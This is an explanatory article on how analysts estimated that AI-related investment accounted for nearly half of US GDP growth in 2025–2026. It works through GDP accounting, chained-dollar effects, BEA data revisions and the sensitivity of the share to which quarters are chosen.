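# AI investment as nearly half of US economic growth in 2026

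## The September 2026 estimate and how US growth is counted

In early September 2026 Christopher Wood, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, estimated that investment in artificial intelligence accounted for nearly 48% of US economic growth over the four quarters ending in the second quarter of 2026. Growth here means the rise in real gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces, adjusted for price changes. Wood also warned that any slowdown in this investment could expose weaknesses in the economy, as Free Press Journal (2026) reported. 5paisa's *AI Boom Fuels Borrowing Surge as Tech Giants Raise $223 Billion* (2026), published on September 4 and based on the same note, adds that he saw little sign of one so far. Other economists put AI's contribution anywhere from a small fraction of growth to about two-thirds of it, and much of the disagreement comes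 from what they choose to count.

Wood is global head of equity strategy at Jefferies in Hong Kong and writes *Greed & Fear*, a weekly letter to investors. He worked for *The Economist* from 1984 to 1994, and according to Money Maze Podcast's *Chris Wood* he has come first among equity strategists in the Asiamoney polls 18 times since 1996. Fortune's *Networking Lunch* (2025), a promotional billing for a conference talk he gave, credits him with three decades of influence on global investors. Journalists usually cite his early warnings about Japan's credit bubble, the dot-com boom and the US housing bubble as the reason to listen to him.

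Wood had doubts about AI spending well before September. Austin (2025), in *Jefferies’ Chris Wood called Japan’s crash and the U.S. housing bubble*, reported that Wood described an "AI capex arms race" in a November 2025 speech in Kuala Lumpur. Capex, or capital expenditure, is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, servers and chips. Wood said it was unclear who would make money from the spending. He expected overinvestment to end in a bust, at some unknown date, and had sold his own shares in the chip designer Nvidia. His doubts don't affect the 48%, which anyone can recalculate from government data, but his warning rests on his judgment of what would happen next.

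Jefferies' *Global Research & Strategy* page describes its research as a service to clients and directs anyone who wants access to a company representative, so the public knows the September estimate through press reports. Neither of the two reports gives the dollar amounts behind the percentage. Wood published a matching calculation for an earlier period in *Global Investment Strategy and Gold* (2026), a set of slides from April. He counted all private investment in information processing equipment, software and data center construction as AI-related, and compared its rise with the rise in GDP.

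### What GDP counts

Economists usually write GDP as a sum of purchases:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Consumption is what households buy. Investment means business purchases of buildings, equipment and software, plus new housing and changes in inventories. It does not include buying shares. Government spending covers public purchases of goods and services, but not transfers such as pensions. Exports are included because Americans produced them, even though foreigners bought them.

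The GDP calculation subtracts imports because the other items already include them. Suppose a US company buys a $1 million server from a factory in Taiwan. Investment and imports each rise by $1 million, and the two entries cancel. US GDP does not change, which is correct because nobody in the United States made the server. The subtraction removes foreign production from a total meant to measure domestic production, and does not mean that imports damage the economy.

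The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), part of the Department of Commerce, compiles these accounts every quarter. It publishes an advance estimate about a month after the quarter ends, then second and third estimates at roughly monthly intervals as fuller data arrive. The latest release before Wood's note was *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026), published on August 26. BEA estimated that real GDP grew at an annual rate of 1.5% in the second quarter, after 2.1% in the first.

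The 1.5% figure is real growth, which means it is adjusted for inflation. Nominal GDP, which is measured in current dollars, grew at an annual rate of 8.0% in the same quarter. Most of that increase came from the prices of goods and services produced in the country, which rose at an annual rate of about 6.4%. The gap between nominal and real growth was unusually wide in 2026, so comparing AI spending in current dollars with real growth, or inflation-adjusted AI spending with nominal growth, can be badly misleading.

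The other convention is that BEA reports quarterly growth at an annual rate, which is the growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a full year. Output in the second quarter of 2026 was about 0.4% higher than in the first, which BEA reports as 1.5%. Wood's estimate compares the second quarter of 2026 with the second quarter of 2025, so it needs no such scaling. His 48% is a share of growth over those four quarters, and dividing AI investment by BEA's headline 1.5% will not reproduce it.

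BEA also calculates gross domestic income by adding up what people and companies earn from production. This should in principle equal GDP, which adds up purchases, because every sale is somebody's income, but the two measures draw on different sources. In the second quarter, real gross domestic income grew at a 2.2% rate, compared with 1.5% for GDP. A discrepancy of that size matters for any claim about a share of growth, because growth is the denominator.

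### Contributions to growth

Economists calculate how much one kind of spending contributed to growth, in percentage points, by dividing the change in that spending by the previous period's total GDP. The table shows a hypothetical economy that produces $1,000 in its first year and $1,020 in its second, with all amounts adjusted for inflation.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change | Contribution (percentage points) |
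|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | $680 | $692 | +$12 | +1.2 |
| AI investment | $20 | $30 | +$10 | +1.0 |
| Other investment | $160 | $164 | +$4 | +0.4 |
| Government spending | $170 | $172 | +$2 | +0.2 |
| Exports | $110 | $112 | +$2 | +0.2 |
| Imports (subtracted) | $140 | $150 | +$10 | −1.0 |
| GDP | $1,000 | $1,020 | +$20 | +2.0 |

AI investment is 2% of this economy in the first year. It grows by 50%, which contributes 1.0 percentage point, or half of the 2.0% growth. A small category can account for a large share of growth if it grows quickly while everything else grows slowly. The share also rises when the rest of the economy weakens, even if AI investment grows no faster, because total growth is smaller.

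Percentages and percentage points are easy to confuse here. In his April slides, Wood calculated that real AI-related investment rose 19.6% over the four quarters to the end of 2025. That rise contributed 1.1 percentage points of the 2.0% growth in GDP, or 56% of it (the published figures are rounded). Saying that AI "added 56% to growth" would be wrong, and "added 1.1% to growth" would be ambiguous.

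The positive shares can also add up to more than 100%, because other items subtract from growth. So when AI investment accounts for nearly half of growth, the other positive items can account for more than the remaining half. In the table, consumption accounts for 60% of growth, AI investment for 50%, and the remaining positive items for another 40%, while imports bring the total back down to 100%. The same thing happens in real data. New Kerala (2026) reported an earlier Jefferies calculation for the first three quarters of 2025, in which AI-related investment made up 44% of the rise in real GDP and household consumption 61%. Those two shares add up to 105%, so the other items together must have subtracted from growth.

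### What the companies buy

BEA classifies spending by the type of product bought and has no category for AI. Economists have to infer AI's contribution from the investment and trade categories where it is likely to appear, as Axios explains in *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026).

Most of the buyers are hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data center companies, chiefly Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Their customers include the AI laboratories. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), by Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve, describes how laboratories build some computing capacity themselves and buy or lease the rest, particularly from cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. The laboratories use this capacity to run experiments, train new models and answer users' requests. Training one leading model can occupy tens of thousands of linked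 processors in a single data center. When a laboratory rents capacity, the investment is counted in GDP when the cloud company buys the machines.

The computers in a data center cost more than the building. In *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimated that a 200-megawatt campus for training AI models costs about $8.2 billion. About two-thirds of that, or $5.5 billion, goes to information technology: specialized chips, the servers that hold them and the network equipment that connects them. The rest pays for real estate and power infrastructure.

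The national accounts count such a campus's building as a structure, its servers and network gear as information processing equipment, and any purchased software separately. Construction figures alone therefore miss most of the cost. Downing (2026), in *Spending on U.S. data center buildings hits record $85 billion annual pace*, reported a 73% rise in a year and noted that the Census Bureau's series leaves out the servers and racks inside. Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, put combined spending on data centers, computers and communications equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2½% of GDP. That is about ten times the $85 billion construction figure, a wider gap than Van Nieuwerburgh's campus would suggest, probably because the official equipment categories also include ordinary office computers.

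The five hyperscalers reported combined capital expenditure of about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025, and Van Nieuwerburgh cites projections of more than $800 billion for 2026. That would for the first time exceed the cash their operations bring in, which helps explain why Wood's note emphasized the $223 billion they had raised in bonds. These totals do not translate directly into US investment, because they include data centers abroad and, in Amazon's case, warehouses.

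### Three questions in one phrase

"AI drove half of growth" can be an answer to any of three questions, and the answers differ widely.

The simplest method counts the full rise in spending. In the invented economy, AI investment rose by $10 and GDP by $20, so the share is 50%. Wood's 48% is also a gross share, meaning that imports are not deducted. In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, an analysis for the Dutch bank ING, James Knightley (2026) used the same three broad categories and got 50.2% for the second quarter of 2026, so Wood's figure is not unusual. A gross share is a fair measure of how important AI has become as a source of demand, but it doesn't account for where the goods were made.

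Someone interested in American jobs and factories will want to know how much US production rose. If $7 of the extra $10 of AI investment in the table was spent on foreign equipment, only $3 was American output, and the contribution drops from 1.0 percentage point to 0.3, or 15% of growth. Actual estimates depend heavily on which imports the economist assigns to AI. Knightley got 36% after subtracting net imports and narrowing the equipment category. Spending also grew faster than production across the whole economy in the second quarter. BEA reported that consumer spending and private fixed investment together grew at an annual rate of 4.2%, while GDP grew at 1.5%. Rising imports account for part of that difference, and government spending also fell.

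The national accounts record only what happened, not what would have happened without the AI boom, which economists call the counterfactual. Companies that built data centers used electricians, power and borrowed money that others might have used. Without that demand, interest rates might have been lower and somebody might have built more houses. If the invented economy would have produced $1 more of housing without the AI boom, the boom raised GDP by $2 instead of $3. Accounting for the counterfactual can also raise the estimate, because people who earn money from data centers spend it, and shareholders spend more when their technology stocks go up.

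Furman's own work shows how easily the questions are confused. In 2025 he calculated that investment in information processing equipment and software, about 4% of GDP, had accounted for 92% of growth in the first half of that year. He did not think the economy would have stood still without AI, though many readers took the figure that way. Fortune (2025) quoted his view that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and growth elsewhere might, very roughly, have made up about half of what AI had added. By November 2026 he had used a large economic model to estimate the counterfactual, and estimated that the data center buildout alone had raised GDP by about 0.3%. That is the effect on the level of GDP after a little over two years of building, so it can't be compared directly with a share of one year's growth.

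Business investment outside technology fell year over year for six quarters in a row up to the start of 2026. Knightley thinks that spending on technology "effectively cannibalised" it. He also notes that the end of a burst of subsidized semiconductor construction pulled down factory building, which would have happened with or without data centers. The fall in other investment doesn't by itself show that the AI boom displaced it, because an ordinary slump in those industries would have the same effect.

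Wood's warning depends on what would happen to the economy without AI investment, but his 48% measures spending. If the hyperscalers cancelled half their orders, factories in Asia would lose many of the sales. US imports would fall along with US investment, so the direct loss to GDP would be smaller than the cut in spending. The size of any further loss would depend on share prices, credit, and whether lower interest rates revived the kinds of building that have been shrinking.

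## How dividing AI investment by total growth gives nearly half

In January 2026 Jefferies published the figures behind an earlier version of its estimate, covering the first three quarters of 2025. Editorji's *AI investment collapse could make US economy vulnerable* (2026) reproduced the amounts, all adjusted for inflation. The last row of the table follows from the others by subtraction.

| | Rise over three quarters | Annualized growth | Share of the rise in GDP |
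|---|---|---|---|
| Real GDP | $438 billion | 2.5% | 100% |
| Household consumption | $268 billion | 2.2% | 61% |
| AI-related investment | $193 billion | 19.8% | 44% |
| Everything else, net | −$23 billion | | −5% |

In the third quarter of 2025, the economy was producing $438 billion a year more than at the end of 2024, and companies were spending $193 billion a year more on the categories Jefferies calls AI-related. Dividing $193 billion by $438 billion gives 44%. Dividing the increase in consumption by the same $438 billion gives 61%.

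The remaining minus 5% is the net contribution of everything else in GDP: other business investment, housing, inventories, government purchases and exports, less imports. The 44% is a gross share, so this row also includes the subtraction for imported AI equipment.

Open Magazine's *AI Investment Collapse Could Expose US Economy to Shock* described the $193 billion as the part of the $438 billion that came from AI-related investment. That wording suggests parts of a whole, which can't add up to more than the whole. It would be more accurate to say that AI-related investment rose by an amount equal to 44% of the rise in GDP.

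Wood probably used the same method for his September figure, but the press coverage does not confirm this. Free Press Journal's *US Tech Giants’ AI Boom Drives $223 Billion Bond Surge* (2026) gives the result and the period without listing the categories. Wood used the same three categories in January and April, so a change in September would be surprising. Knightley calculated 50.2% for the same period, or 44% when he counted only computers, peripheral equipment and software, so Wood's 48% is closer to the broader result. They may have used different data releases or adjusted construction costs for inflation differently, and either would be enough to explain the two-point gap.

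### What the three categories contain

The January figures also include a lot of ordinary spending under the AI label. Annualized growth of 19.8% is about 14.5% over three quarters. If that increase was $193 billion, the three categories must have started at about $1.3 trillion a year. The five hyperscalers spent a little over $400 billion worldwide in 2025. Other companies buy AI equipment too, but much of the $1.3 trillion has nothing to do with AI.

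The 44% can still be right even though AI accounts for a minority of total investment in these categories, because the calculation uses only the increase. It assumes that AI caused the whole increase, which is more reasonable for some categories than for others.

Information processing equipment is the broadest of the three categories. Knightley points out that it includes medical instruments, photocopiers and printers, and he prefers to count only computers and peripheral equipment. BEA does not separate data center servers from office computers even in this narrower group. Knightley assumes that AI explains the overwhelming majority of the recent increase.

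Trade and company data support his view on computers. The research group Epoch AI found that growth in US computer investment since mid-2023 closely matched both net imports of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models, and the growth of Nvidia's sales to American customers. Ordinary office purchases would not produce that pattern. Companies may even have cut back on other computers to pay for AI, in which case AI spending rose by more than total computer investment did.

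AI's share of software investment is harder to judge. BEA counts programs that companies buy, commission or write for their own use, so the category includes payroll and booking systems as well as tools built around AI models. Knightley assumes that AI accounts for most of the increase here too, but software has no equivalent of Nvidia's sales figures to test this against. Epoch AI excludes software from its measure of the data center buildout.

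The choice matters because software is a large category. MishTalk's economics blog post *How Much Did AI Spending Boost 2025 First-Half GDP?* found that software investment rose by $32 billion between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, while investment in computers and peripherals rose by $39 billion, so software made up 45% of the combined increase. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) at the Federal Reserve likewise found in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* that software and computers were the largest positive contributors among AI-related categories from 2025 through early 2026.

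Data center construction is the smallest of the three and has the clearest link to AI, though some data centers serve ordinary cloud computing. BEA includes these buildings in office construction, as MishTalk notes, so analysts use the Census Bureau's separate monthly series. Advisor Perspectives (2025) put the spending at about $41 billion a year in July 2025, less than 5% of private nonresidential construction. In Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn examined the contribution of computers and software and concluded that adding data center construction through 2025 would not change the overall picture. In Knightley's figures for the second quarter of 2026, data center construction and all equipment other than computers together add only about six percentage points, raising the share from 44% to 50.2%.

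Subtracting the growth that would have been normal before the boom removes some of the ordinary spending from the total. If the three categories would have grown by 5% a year without AI, that growth accounts for about $50 billion of the $193 billion over three quarters. The remaining $143 billion equals 33% of the rise in GDP, compared with 44% before the adjustment. The 5% is only an illustration, and a faster normal pace would lower the share further.

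Epoch AI takes a similar approach with actual data, extending the 2015–2022 trend in computer investment as a share of GDP and attributing everything above it to AI. The path that trend would have taken becomes less certain as more time passes after 2022. Soto and colleagues warn that such estimates may become less reliable as other changes in the economy affect the comparison.

### What AI spending the categories leave out

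Electricity supply is the most obvious omission. Data centers need power plants, transmission lines and substations, but the three categories include none of these. Knightley observes that data centers and power generation were the only kinds of construction still growing in mid-2026. Soto and colleagues include power facilities in their measure, but this also counts spending unrelated to AI, since utilities also build for households, factories and electric cars.

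Research and development is also missing. The national accounts treat it as investment, so what an AI laboratory pays researchers to design a new model can raise GDP without appearing under equipment, software or data centers. Companies' payments to use AI models are generally a running cost, like electricity, and do not count as investment.

Two estimates for the second quarter of 2025 suggest how much the result depends on which categories are counted. In *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP*, Klein (2025) counted data center construction, computers and communications equipment. He estimated that GDP was 0.2–0.3% larger than it would have been if this spending had kept to its trend since 2011. Panday and Gruenwald at S&P Global made the same kind of comparison but also counted power construction, software, research and development, and the rest of information processing equipment. They estimated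 that GDP was about 0.5% larger, roughly double Klein's figure. Both estimates measure the effect on the size of the economy rather than on its growth over a year.

Klein also suspects that the official data miss some of what the five largest builders spend. If he is right, the categories are both too broad and incomplete. Company accounts do not solve the problem. Soto and colleagues note that hyperscalers' reported capital expenditure includes land and projects unrelated to AI, and increasingly leaves out data centers they lease from others. The national accounts do include leased data centers, because they count buildings regardless of who owns them.

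### Why inflation-adjusted amounts do not add up

Jefferies divided one inflation-adjusted dollar amount by another. This method exaggerates the share of any product that has become cheaper relative to everything else.

BEA adjusts each kind of spending with its own price index and expresses the result in the prices of a base year, currently 2017. If the price of a certain server has halved since then, $1 million spent on these servers today counts as $2 million in 2017 dollars. If restaurant prices have risen by a third, $1 million spent on meals counts as $750,000. The server spending is then more than two and a half times as large as the restaurant spending in the data, although the buyers paid the same amount.

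BEA calculates GDP growth by comparing each period with the one before, using the prices of both, and linking these comparisons into a chain, rather than by adding up such amounts. A product's weight in growth therefore depends on current prices rather than 2017 prices. The results are called chained dollars. In the base year, the components add up exactly to total GDP, but their sum moves away from the total as relative prices change, so BEA publishes a separate table for comparing contributions to growth.

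The January figures allow a rough check on how much this matters:

1. GDP growth of 2.5% a year is about 1.87% over three quarters. If that equals $438 billion, real GDP started at about $23.4 trillion. In current prices it was closer to $30 trillion, so Jefferies must have used 2017 dollars.
2. AI-related investment started at about $1.33 trillion in the same dollars, or 5.7% of GDP.
3. In current prices the categories were smaller. Furman put equipment and software at 4% of GDP in the first half of 2025, and data center construction adds a little over 0.1%.
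4. Growth of 14.5% in a category worth 4.1% of GDP contributes about 0.6 percentage points. Divided by 1.87%, that is 32%.

With BEA's growth weights, the gross share for early 2025 is roughly a third, compared with Jefferies' 44%. The 4% is rounded, so the share could be anywhere from about 28% to 36%, which means rounding can't explain the whole gap.

The same correction lowers consumption's share of growth only slightly, from 61% to about 59%, because consumption is about two-thirds of GDP in current prices and slightly more in 2017 dollars. The shares for AI investment and consumption then add up to a little over 90%, so "everything else" goes from slightly negative to slightly positive. The minus 5% in the first table may therefore come from the arithmetic, and it is weak evidence that the rest of the economy was shrinking.

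If Wood calculated his September figure in the same way, it is probably too high for the same reason. Knightley's 50.2% does not rule this out, because he also presents the investment data in chained 2017 dollars and may have done the same division. The agreement between the two figures confirms that Wood made no arithmetic error, but it is not independent evidence that AI investment contributed half of growth.

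Price adjustment also affects how fast the categories appear to grow. BEA counts a better chip at the same price as more investment because the buyer gets more computing power for the money. Epoch AI notes that real investment in computers has therefore grown faster than spending on them. Real investment in construction grew more slowly than spending because building costs rose. By mid-2026, chip prices were also rising steeply, according to Knightley, so an increase in spending on computers no longer meant that real investment had grown even faster.

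### How other gross estimates compare

The best-known gross estimate is Harvard economist Furman's 92% for the first half of 2025. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*, reported that Furman had also recalculated growth without information processing equipment and software, and found that the rest of GDP grew at an annual rate of 0.1%.

The headline on that article credits data centers, but Furman's categories left out data center buildings and covered all business computers and software investment in the country. His 92% measures information technology in general, and treating it as a figure for AI requires assuming that AI caused the increase.

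Fortune (2025) had reported a similar finding by the research firm Renaissance Macro a few weeks earlier. Using the same two categories, the firm estimated that AI investment had added more to growth so far that year than all consumer spending. Consumer spending is many times larger than AI investment, but it had hardly grown in those months. With the third quarter included, the Jefferies figures show consumer spending again adding more, $268 billion compared with $193 billion for AI investment.

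The highest recent estimate comes from the investment firm Apollo. Its November 2026 *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth* put AI investment's contribution at about 1.3 percentage points over three quarters, out of total growth of roughly 2%. Software and computers were the largest parts. MishTalk's *How Much Did AI Spending Contribute to Revised Fourth-Quarter 2025 GDP?* gave an even larger share for that quarter. It counted research and development along with equipment and software, and found that their increase exceeded the entire rise in GDP.

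| Estimate | Period | Categories | Share of real GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman, in Lichtenberg | First half of 2025 | Information processing equipment, software | 92% |
| Wood, in Editorji | First three quarters of 2025 | Information processing equipment, software, data center construction | 44% |
| Wood, April 2026 slides | Four quarters to the end of 2025 | Same three | 56% |
| MishTalk | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Information processing equipment, software, research and development | Over 100% |
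| Wood, in Free Press Journal | Four quarters to mid-2026 | Probably the same three | Nearly 48% |
| Knightley, broad | Four quarters to mid-2026 | Information processing equipment, software, data center construction | 50.2% |
| Knightley, narrow | Four quarters to mid-2026 | Computers and peripherals, software | 44% |
| Apollo | Three quarters, published November 2026 | AI investment, led by software and computers | About 65% |

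The choice of period explains much more of this range than the choice of categories, mainly because total growth varied so much from quarter to quarter. Differences in categories explain little. Furman counted less than Wood but got a share twice as large, and Knightley's result fell by only six points when he narrowed his list.

### Why the share can exceed 100%

AI's share of growth depends strongly on total growth, as Wood's two calculations for 2025 show. AI-related investment contributed about 1.1 percentage points a year in both, but including the fourth quarter lowered GDP growth from 2.5% to 2.0%, which raised the share from 44% to 56%.

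Growth was so weak in the fourth quarter of 2025 that the share exceeded 100%. BEA estimated at the time that GDP grew at an annual rate of 0.7%, or about $42 billion in 2017 dollars. MishTalk listed increases of $51.5 billion for equipment, $8.1 billion for software and $14.5 billion for research and development, or $74 billion in all. Equipment alone rose by more than GDP. The economy outside these three categories, after subtracting imports, must have made a negative contribution to growth.

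A share above 100% can therefore be correct, but it is hard to interpret. If GDP had grown by $10 billion that quarter, the same $74 billion would have been 740% of growth, and at zero growth the share is undefined. When GDP falls, the share turns negative even if AI investment is growing fast, as happened in the first quarter of 2025, when US output shrank slightly. For that quarter, MishTalk divided by the growth of business investment instead and found that software and computers accounted for about 81% of it. This is a sensible alternative, but readers could easily mistake it for a share of GDP growth.

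Percentage points are a steadier measure than the share of growth. Wood estimated AI investment's contribution at 1.1 points a year in both of his calculations for 2025. Lisa Shalett of Morgan Stanley, whom Lichtenberg also quotes, put the effect of data center spending at roughly one point. Apollo's 1.3 points accumulated over three quarters, or about 1.7 points over a full year. If Apollo's categories are similar to Wood's, the contribution rose in 2026, and slow growth elsewhere doesn't fully explain the higher share.

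### What a gross share can be used for

A gross share measures demand, so it can support Jefferies' description of AI investment as the main source of growth in 2025 after consumption, if "source of growth" means additional purchases. That measure may be enough for a bank deciding which industries to study or a supplier planning for orders.

It is also useful for comparisons over time, as long as the categories stay the same. Advisor Perspectives reported that in the first half of 2025, equipment and software together made their largest contribution to growth in decades, about as large as during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. Office computers and payroll software were in the data in both periods, so including them distorts this comparison less than it distorts a claim about AI alone.

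This share does not measure how much growth would disappear without AI. *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (PYMNTS, 2026) quotes the JPMorgan Chase economist Michael Feroli as saying, "You can't just take out AI and leave everything else unchanged." Like Furman, he thought the boom might be squeezing out other activity.

Jefferies went further in January, arguing that the economy was clearly vulnerable to a collapse in AI spending because that spending had driven so much of its growth. The size of the share alone does not establish this. Consumption had a larger share, but households rarely cut their total spending sharply. The risk also depends on how suddenly companies could stop buying, and AI investment is easier to postpone than groceries or rent.

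The arithmetic does support a narrower version of the warning, because investment adds to growth only while it is rising. If companies had kept AI-related investment at its late-2025 level, a record at the time, throughout 2026, its gross contribution would have fallen from 1.1 points to zero even if no one had cancelled a project. Imports of AI equipment would probably have stopped rising too, so GDP growth would have slowed by less than 1.1 points.

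## How data revisions and the choice of quarters change the share

BEA changed its growth figures considerably in the three months after Wood's note. Its estimate for the second quarter of 2026 was 1.5% when the note appeared, and it raised that to 2.2% on September 30. It put third-quarter growth at 3.4% in October and at 4.3% in late November. Faster growth lowers AI's share unless AI investment also rises in the data. These revisions probably change the 48% by only a few points, because BEA also lowered its estimates for the second half of 2025, which is half of the period Wood covered.

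### How BEA revises its estimates

BEA doesn't have all the data when it publishes the advance estimate, so it fills the gaps with assumptions. It replaces those assumptions in the second and third estimates as survey results come in. For its August estimate, BEA had new results from the Census Bureau's quarterly survey of services and trade figures for June. It revised consumer spending up, but also imports, and GDP growth stayed at 1.5%.

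The estimates for the first quarter of 2026 were revised much more. The last column shows how these revisions would change AI's share if AI investment had contributed 1.0 percentage point to that quarter's annualized growth.

| Estimate for the first quarter of 2026 | GDP growth | Share for a contribution of 1.0 point |
|---|---|---|
| Advance | 2.0% | 50% |
| Second | 1.6% | 63% |
| Third | 2.1% | 48% |
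| Annual update | 2.5% | 40% |

BEA cut its estimate of first-quarter growth to 1.6% mainly because it lowered its figures for investment and consumer spending (*GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 1st Quarter 2026*, 2026). Wiseman (2026) reported in *US economy expanded at solid 2.1% pace in January-March, government says* that the increase a month later came largely from imports, which now subtracted 1.49 points from growth instead of 2.59. The estimate rose by only half a point because BEA cut its figure for consumer spending again.

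The 2.5% comes from the annual update, in which BEA revises several years of data every September. The 2026 update covered the first quarter of 2021 through the first quarter of 2026. BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) lists the slower sources that BEA adds in this update, including a large annual survey of businesses, National Science Foundation surveys and tax returns. The newest tax returns were for 2023, so BEA has not yet checked its figures for 2025 and 2026 against tax data, and later updates could change them again.

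BEA also adopted new price indexes in the update, including one for software bought by households. Those purchases count as consumption, so the index does not directly affect the business software in Wood's calculation.

### What changed in the second and third quarters of 2026

BEA published its third estimate for the second quarter on the same day as the annual update, so the increase in estimated growth from 1.5% to 2.2% reflects both. BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) attributes the increase mainly to higher investment, consumer spending and government spending. *US economy grew a solid 2.2% in the second quarter, government says* (Wiseman, 2026) reports that economists had expected little or no change. Business investment grew at a 9% rate in the revised data.

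The income data suggest that the August estimate of GDP growth was too low. In the August data, gross domestic income grew 0.7 points faster than GDP. By late November the gap had narrowed to 0.1 points, with income growth at 2.3% and GDP growth at 2.2%, mostly because BEA had revised GDP growth up.

Among the categories that Wood counts, investment in computers and related equipment grew at a 37.4% rate in the third quarter and software at 9.6%, according to the October figures reported in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026). Business investment as a whole grew at a 12.7% rate. Inventories also rose, mainly at wholesalers and manufacturers, according to BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). A server in a distributor's warehouse counts as inventory, so Wood's categories exclude it until a company buys it.

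A month later, the estimate of business investment growth was 16.1%. *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎* (牛, 2026), a report for the Chinese financial news agency Cailianshe, gives the breakdown. The estimate of growth in equipment investment rose only from 20.9% to 21.8%. Investment in intellectual property, which is mostly software and research, grew 13.6%, and software contributed 8.9 points of that. Software makes up roughly half of intellectual property investment, so it must have grown about 18%, nearly twice the October figure.

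IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026) reports that the software revision mainly reflected new producer-price data, so companies did not necessarily spend more on software than BEA had thought in October. If prices rose less than BEA had assumed, the same spending bought more software, and real investment was higher. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised current-dollar GDP growth by 0.6 points and real GDP growth by 0.9, so lower inflation also accounts for about 0.3 points of the revision to real GDP growth.

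### Growth by quarter, before and after the revisions

The table compares BEA's estimates at the time of Wood's note with those of late November. All are annualized rates.

| Quarter | Early September 2026 | Late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | −0.6% | 0.1% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 3.8% | 4.0% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 4.4% | Between 3.4% and 4.3% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.5% | 0.2% |
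| First quarter of 2026 | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Not yet published | 4.3% |

The new figures for 2025 come from a chart by Brown (2026) in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. The range for the third quarter of 2025 follows from two press descriptions. Rainey called October's 3.4% the fastest growth in a year, so growth a year earlier must have been above 3.4%. 牛 called 4.3% the fastest since the end of 2023, so growth a year earlier must also have been below 4.3%. The 2.5% annualized growth that Jefferies used for the first three quarters of 2025 implies the older rate of −0.6%.

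### The share with revised data

Growth over four quarters is close to the average of the four annualized rates. For Wood's period, from the third quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, that average is 2.1% using the figures available in early September and between 2.1% and 2.3% using the November figures. The upward revision to the second quarter of 2026 alone would have raised the average by almost 0.2 points, but the downward revisions to late 2025 cancel some or all of that increase.

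The numerator is harder to update. Since April 2026, BEA has published its detailed tables only in an online database. BEA explains in its releases which broad components moved, but recalculating the numerator exactly requires the old and new tables for each of Wood's categories. A 48% share of 2.1% growth is a contribution of about 1.0 percentage point. The next table illustrates how the share changes if that contribution was somewhat higher in the revised data.

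| Contribution of AI investment | Share if GDP grew 2.1% | Share if GDP grew 2.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 point | 48% | 43% |
| 1.1 points | 52% | 48% |
| 1.2 points | 57% | 52% |

The 48% share for the four quarters to mid-2026 still holds if the revisions raised AI's contribution by no more than about a tenth of a percentage point. BEA raised its estimate of investment in the second quarter, but it may have lowered its estimate of AI-related investment in 2025, so the first row is still possible. The revised share is probably between the low 40s and the low 50s.

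GDP grew by 2.3% over the four quarters to the third quarter of 2026, so only the right-hand column applies. A contribution of 1.0 point is probably too low for this period, because the period includes the very strong third quarter. According to 牛, equipment contributed 8.2 points to that quarter's growth in business investment, and intellectual property contributed 5.2 points, about 65% of which came from software. Business investment is roughly 14% of GDP, so equipment and software together added about 1.6 points to annualized GDP growth. That figure includes trucks, aircraft and factory machines, so AI's part was probably smaller.

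If AI investment had been adding 1.0 percentage point to growth at an annual rate and then added 1.6 points in the third quarter, it would have contributed about 1.15 points over the four quarters, or 50% of growth. If its contribution had stayed at 1.0 point, the share would be 43%. The result is close to Wood's figure even though the economy grew much faster in the latest quarter. In that quarter alone, all equipment and software accounted for a little under 40% of growth.

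### How the start and end quarters move the result

The latest data available in early September determined Wood's period, but other periods would have been just as reasonable. The next table keeps AI's contribution fixed at 1.0 point a year and changes only the period.

| Four quarters ending in | GDP growth | AI's share | Growth data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.0% | 50% | Early September |
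| First quarter of 2026 | 2.7% | 37% | Early September |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 2.1% | 48% | Early September |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% | 43% | Late November |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 3.0% | 33% | Late November, with a forecast for the last quarter |

The share falls from 50% to 37% and returns to 48% within half a year, with no change in AI investment. The period ending in the first quarter of 2026 includes both of the strong middle quarters of 2025. The period ending a quarter later replaces the first of them with the weak second quarter of 2026.

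The last row uses the Atlanta Fed's GDPNow estimate of 2.9% growth for the fourth quarter of 2026, reported in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026). If that is about right, the near-zero final quarter of 2025 will drop out of the four-quarter calculation and growth will jump to 3.0%. AI investment would then have to contribute more than 1.4 points to keep its share at 48%. A headline in early 2027 about AI's falling share of growth could therefore be correct even while AI investment was growing faster than ever.

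That weak quarter also makes it harder to compare Wood's estimates. A 43-day government shutdown held down output at the end of 2025. According to Wiseman, federal spending and investment fell at a 16.6% rate in the fourth quarter and then rose at a 9.4% rate in the first quarter of 2026. Wood's April estimate of 56% covered the four quarters of 2025, so it included the fall but not the rebound. His September estimate of 48% included both, so some of the drop between the two estimates probably has nothing to do with AI.

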